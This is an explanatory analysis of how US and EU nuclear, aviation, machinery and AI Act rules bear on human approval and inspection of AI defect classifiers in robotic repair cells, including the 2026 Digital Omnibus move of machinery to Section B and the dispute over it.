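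The Atomic Energy Commission adopted Appendix B in 1970, with human workers and inspectors in mind. An AI system is not an individual, so the safest reading is that its result can inform a human inspector but cannot replace the inspection. Hold points must also be documented, which fits poorly with software that decides case by case whether to wait for a person. A plant could instead put a fixed hold point before every cut and use the AI's confidence only to decide how much evidence the representative has to review.

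Criterion X also requires the plant to monitor the process, the equipment and the people when inspecting the finished material is impossible or impractical. If neither inspection nor monitoring is enough alone, the plant must do both. A record of the robot's force and depth is a form of process monitoring. It can't show whether the part had a defect before the repair, so a repair cell would normally need an inspection as well.

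The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (1956) includes rules on reporting problems during construction. These rules define a "basic component" to include the inspection and testing services associated with safety-related hardware, whoever supplies them. A component is defective if it departs from the purchase requirements in a way that could create a substantial safety hazard. A supplier whose classifier missed more flaws than the contract allowed might therefore have delivered a defective component, even if the robot worked properly.

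US airlines have a similar system. Under 14 CFR Part 121, an airline must designate the maintenance work that could endanger an aircraft if done badly, and an authorised inspector must check that work. Section 121.371 bars anyone from performing these inspections on their own work. The airline's manual must also limit who can overrule an inspector.

Under US aviation rules, a person who did the work may not perform the required inspection, but it is unclear who did the work when a robot blends a blade. The rules define a person as an individual or an organisation, which excludes the robot. The most likely candidates are the technician who set up the repair and the reviewer who approved it, so a careful airline would not let either of them perform the inspection. The rule does not mention software, but the same reasoning applies to an AI model that labels a nick and later checks the blend,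 because the model is inspecting the result of its own decision.

These protections apply to the inspection of work, and a reviewer who approves a repair before grinding starts may not have them. An airline could extend them to the reviewer by designating that approval as a required inspection. This would be worthwhile for blades, because a manager under schedule pressure would find it harder to overturn a refusal.

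Certification adds a further condition for non-destructive testing, which uses methods such as X-rays, ultrasound and penetrant dye to find flaws without damaging the part. The international standard ISO 9712 has three levels of certificate:

- Level 1 staff set up the equipment and carry out tests under supervision, but are not responsible for interpreting the results.
- Level 2 staff interpret and evaluate results against the applicable standard.
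- Level 3 staff can also establish the test procedures.

Aerospace companies commonly use equivalent standards, NAS 410 in the United States and EN 4179 in Europe. These standards may not cover an ordinary camera inspection of a blade's surface.

An AI system that labels indications does much of a Level 2 inspector's work, but only a person can be certified, so a certified inspector has to remain responsible for the interpretation. This is simple enough for the scans that the AI flags. But if nobody looks at the unflagged scans, only software has interpreted them, and a manufacturer would need to show that its customer or regulator accepts this.

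The certificate is also limited evidence that someone can check an AI. Candidates need training, experience and adequate eyesight, and they must pass examinations, but none of these requirements measures how often they notice a wrong label on a screen. A manufacturer would have to test that separately, for example by including deliberately mislabelled cases.

### When a machine may start by itself

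The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets safety requirements for the design of machines. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by the French workplace-safety organisation EUROGIP.

The regulation treats machines that work together under common control as a single machine, so it covers a scanner, robot and sander that form one repair cell. A company that builds a cell for its own use has the same duties as a manufacturer that sells one.

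Under section 1.2.3 of Annex III, a machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. The same applies to restarting after a stoppage and to significant changes in operating conditions. However, a machine in automatic mode may do all of these without anyone intervening, provided that no hazardous situation results.

The exception is wide because the Machinery Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A robot that sands sound paint behind a closed guard injures nobody, so section 1.2.3 would not make it wait for approval. The same is true of a robot that grinds the wrong blade. The blade might later fail in an aircraft and hurt someone, but the regulation defines a danger zone as an area within or around the machine, which suggests that this rule does not cover such harm.

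If the approval button also starts the robot, the person pressing it must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and allow people time to leave or stop it. Keeping the approval separate from the start command avoids placing these duties on a remote reviewer.

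Section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors not lead to hazardous situations, so a manufacturer cannot assume the reviewer will never approve a dangerous movement. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Afterwards, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be hazardous, including while the machine is learning.

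Further requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

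The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The paint-repair policy of Hemes and colleagues, which learns from the results of each repair, seems to qualify, as does a detector that changes whenever a reviewer corrects it. It is less clear whether a classifier that engineers train once and then leave unchanged qualifies, because its behaviour came from machine learning but it no longer evolves. A manufacturer can avoid the question by meeting all three requirements, since a repair robot needs a defined work area and a decision log anyway.

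The recording requirement covers only the safety system's decisions, such as stopping because a person entered the cell, and the data serve only to show a national authority that the machine complies. It would not normally cover a defect label such as "nick" or "dent", so an airline investigating a bad blend would depend on whatever approval record the repair shop had chosen to keep. The regulation separately requires a five-year log of certain interventions and of the installed versions of the safety software.

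Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, may be more useful to reviewers. Designers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, and must consider principles such as avoiding both a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that demands long concentration. Where relevant, an autonomous machine should also communicate its planned actions and the reasons for them in a form operators can understand. A screen that shows only "Approve repair?" while the queue grows would be hard to reconcile with these principles. A reviewer at a remote desk may not legally count as an operator, although deciding whether the robot can proceed seems to be part of operating it.

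An owner who removes the approval step after buying the cell may take on a manufacturer's duties if the removal is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the manufacturer had not planned for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new guards or similar protective measures. Removing a check on paint defects would rarely meet these conditions, so the regulation offers little protection against an owner who gradually stops reviewing repairs.

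ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has a similar focus. Part 1 of the 2025 edition covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete application, including the cell and its tools. The standard affects approval mainly through its rules about who controls the robot. For example, while a technician is using the hand-held control inside the cell, no other source should be able to start the robot, and that has to include a remote reviewer's approval.

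### How the AI Act now treats machinery

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those used as safety components in regulated products. Annex I lists the laws on those products in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, but apply to manufacturers of Section B products only through the legislation on those products.

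Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted in a law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

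The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission has to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but the exact wording is still to come.

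The AI Act's closest requirement to an approval point is human oversight. Under Article 14, people must be able to effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. This includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be aware of automation bias. The article does not generally require approval before each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

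A factory could therefore comply with Article 14 in some cases by letting an inspector watch the robot and stop it. That would be weak oversight of a blade repair, because a reviewer can disregard a wrong label only before the first cut. The Commission could use the delegated acts to require an approval point wherever a machine's action is irreversible and a mistake could endanger someone.

The list of articles that the delegated acts must reflect omits Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Machinery Regulation mostly addresses how manufacturers design and build machines. Even if the Commission required a good approval screen, a factory could still, under this regulation, assign an untrained reviewer to it and allow two seconds for each repair. National law on the safe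 use of work equipment would still apply, but its main purpose is to protect workers.

### Whether a defect classifier is a safety component

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system built into a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs a third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an independent body checks that the machine meets the legal requirements.

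The Digital Omnibus changed the first test. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. New Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, automation, convenience and certain other functions. Article 6(1b) reverses that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

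The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) use two home heating systems to illustrate what counts as a safety component. One AI system makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the system is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. The other schedules heating around a household's habits. It is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave people cold or raise their bills. The draft predates the final version of the new law, but Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) follow much the same reasoning.

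A classifier for specks in car paint resembles the heating schedule because its purpose is to improve the car's appearance, and a missed speck or thinner clear coat would not normally endanger anyone. But because of the word "solely", the exclusion would no longer cover the AI if it also decided whether a person was standing in the cell.

A nick in a compressor blade is closer to the gas appliance. The European Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting wear in parts whose failure could harm people. Its examples of malfunction include false positives, false negatives and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions. If a classifier labels a deep nick as a permitted dent, a weakened blade could return to service. Article 6(1b) therefore seems to apply even if the supplier markets the product as a quality-control tool.

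| | Speck in car paint | Nick in a compressor blade |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the classifier | Appearance | Keeping unsafe blades out of service |
| Likely result of an error | Visible speck or thinner clear coat | Weakened blade in an engine |
| Safety component? | Probably not | Probably |
| High-risk under the AI Act? | No, on these facts | Only if the repair cell needs third-party assessment |

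The text leaves several doubts about the blade, including whether the danger must come from the product that contains the AI. The classifier is a component of the repair cell, but the blade would fail in an engine, which is a different product under different legislation. The definition does not expressly require the danger to come from the same product as the AI, but the draft guidelines refer to risks in "the product context", and a manufacturer could argue that this means the cell.

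It is also unclear how much human approval affects the system's regulatory classification. A manufacturer might argue that a classifier's failure would not endanger anyone because an inspector checks every blade. The draft guidelines give this argument some support, since they consider how much influence the AI has over the hazard. But it would be safer to classify the system on the assumption that its errors get past the inspectors, unless the manufacturer has measured how many they catch.

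A smaller problem is whether damage to property counts. The general definition of a safety component covers danger to people or property, while Article 6(1b) refers only to health and safety. The European Commission counts damage to property as harm but excludes purely financial loss without a safety hazard. Grinding a sound blade until it has to be scrapped damages property, but the main consequence may be the cost of a new blade. If so, a missed nick is much more likely than a false call to make the classifier a safety component.

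The second condition may matter most. The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment for the categories in Part A of its Annex I, which include machines with self-evolving, machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. In that regulation, a safety function carries out a protective measure, such as stopping the robot when someone approaches. Choosing which blade to grind is not a protective measure. If conventional guards and controllers protect the workers, the cell may not need third-party assessment. In that case, its classifier would not be high-risk under Article 6(1), even if an error could damage an engine.

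If that reading is right, the new human-oversight requirements for machinery would not cover the blade classifier. A person-detection system in the same cell could be high-risk while the software that decides where to remove metal is not. This follows from the purpose of machinery law, and it means the main protection for the blade has to come from aviation rules.

Even if a classifier is not high-risk, the companies that supply or use it have some obligations under the AI Act. As amended, Article 4 requires them to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. A paint shop could meet part of this duty by showing its inspectors the kinds of defect that the classifier most often gets wrong.

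### What aviation rules add

Under EU maintenance rules, authorised certifying staff must release a repaired component to service after verifying that the organisation has done the work properly. A person therefore has to take responsibility at the end, but the rules do not specifically require anyone to approve an AI system's defect label before a robot starts grinding. A repair shop has to set that approval point in its own procedures, within the limits of the approved repair instructions.

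EASA's guidance on AI offers a way to judge what changes when a shop removes the approval. A 2024 concept paper from the agency sorts machine-learning systems by how people and AI share decisions:

- At level 1, the AI supplies information or suggestions and a person decides what to do.
- At level 2, the AI can also carry out actions while a person directs or supervises it and can take over.
- At level 3, the AI decides and acts with little or no supervision.

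Software that labels a nick for a technician to assess is at level 1. If a robot then carries out the repair that the technician has approved, the combined system is closer to level 2. Letting the robot act on the label alone would move the system towards level 3. The 2024 guidance does not cover level 3 in detail, so a shop that drops the approval point has much less guidance from the agency on how to show that its system is safe.

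The concept paper is not binding. EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts several kinds of aviation rules on AI safety components. Neither the proposal nor the Omnibus requires a person to approve every blade repair.

### The dispute over moving machinery

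Machinery makers and technology companies wanted the change because they expected to face two sets of requirements for the same machine. The VDMA, which represents German machinery makers, insisted that the Machinery Regulation move to Section B and said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution that might add to the confusion. Its deputy executive director, Hartmut Rauen, argued in plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* that the AI Act was causing uncertainty and delaying the use of industrial AI.

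DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology trade association, estimates that ending double conformity assessment will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. This figure is a maximum, and it comes from an organisation that campaigned for the change. The final saving will depend on the delegated acts. If they repeat most of the AI Act's requirements, manufacturers will still have to do much of the work.

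Trade unions oppose the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's case. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that nobody yet knows how fully its protections will carry over.

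The unions are right that the AI Act already dealt with some of the duplication. For Section A products, the AI requirements are part of the existing conformity assessment, and companies can combine their risk-management and quality systems. The term "double assessment" therefore overstates the old burden, although manufacturers would still have had to follow two laws and two sets of standards. EUROGIP takes the middle view that the change is meant to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that its effect will depend on the delegated acts.

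Ståhl and Romani are less convincing when they write that the move temporarily leaves manufacturers without an equivalent set of AI rules. The AI Act's requirements for product-related AI had not yet begun to apply, and the same law postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They would not have applied to machinery before that date even if it had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation's requirements on self-evolving systems, including the one-year record of safety decisions, will apply from January 2027. That record might help an authority investigate the forklift, but the regulation would not give a union safety representative a right to it.

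Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act, and a high-risk system that follows them will be presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. Ståhl and Romani accept that this provides some continuity, but point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to carry out risk assessments now, using current technical standards and scientific knowledge, because a lack of standards does not remove their liability.

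The stronger objection is that the delegated acts could be late or weak. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block an act by objecting within two months, or four if they extend the period. With machinery in Section B, the AI Act's detailed requirements would not automatically apply instead. The Commission can reduce this risk by publishing a draft well before 2028, as the unions ask. This would also give manufacturers time to redesign their approval screens and logs.
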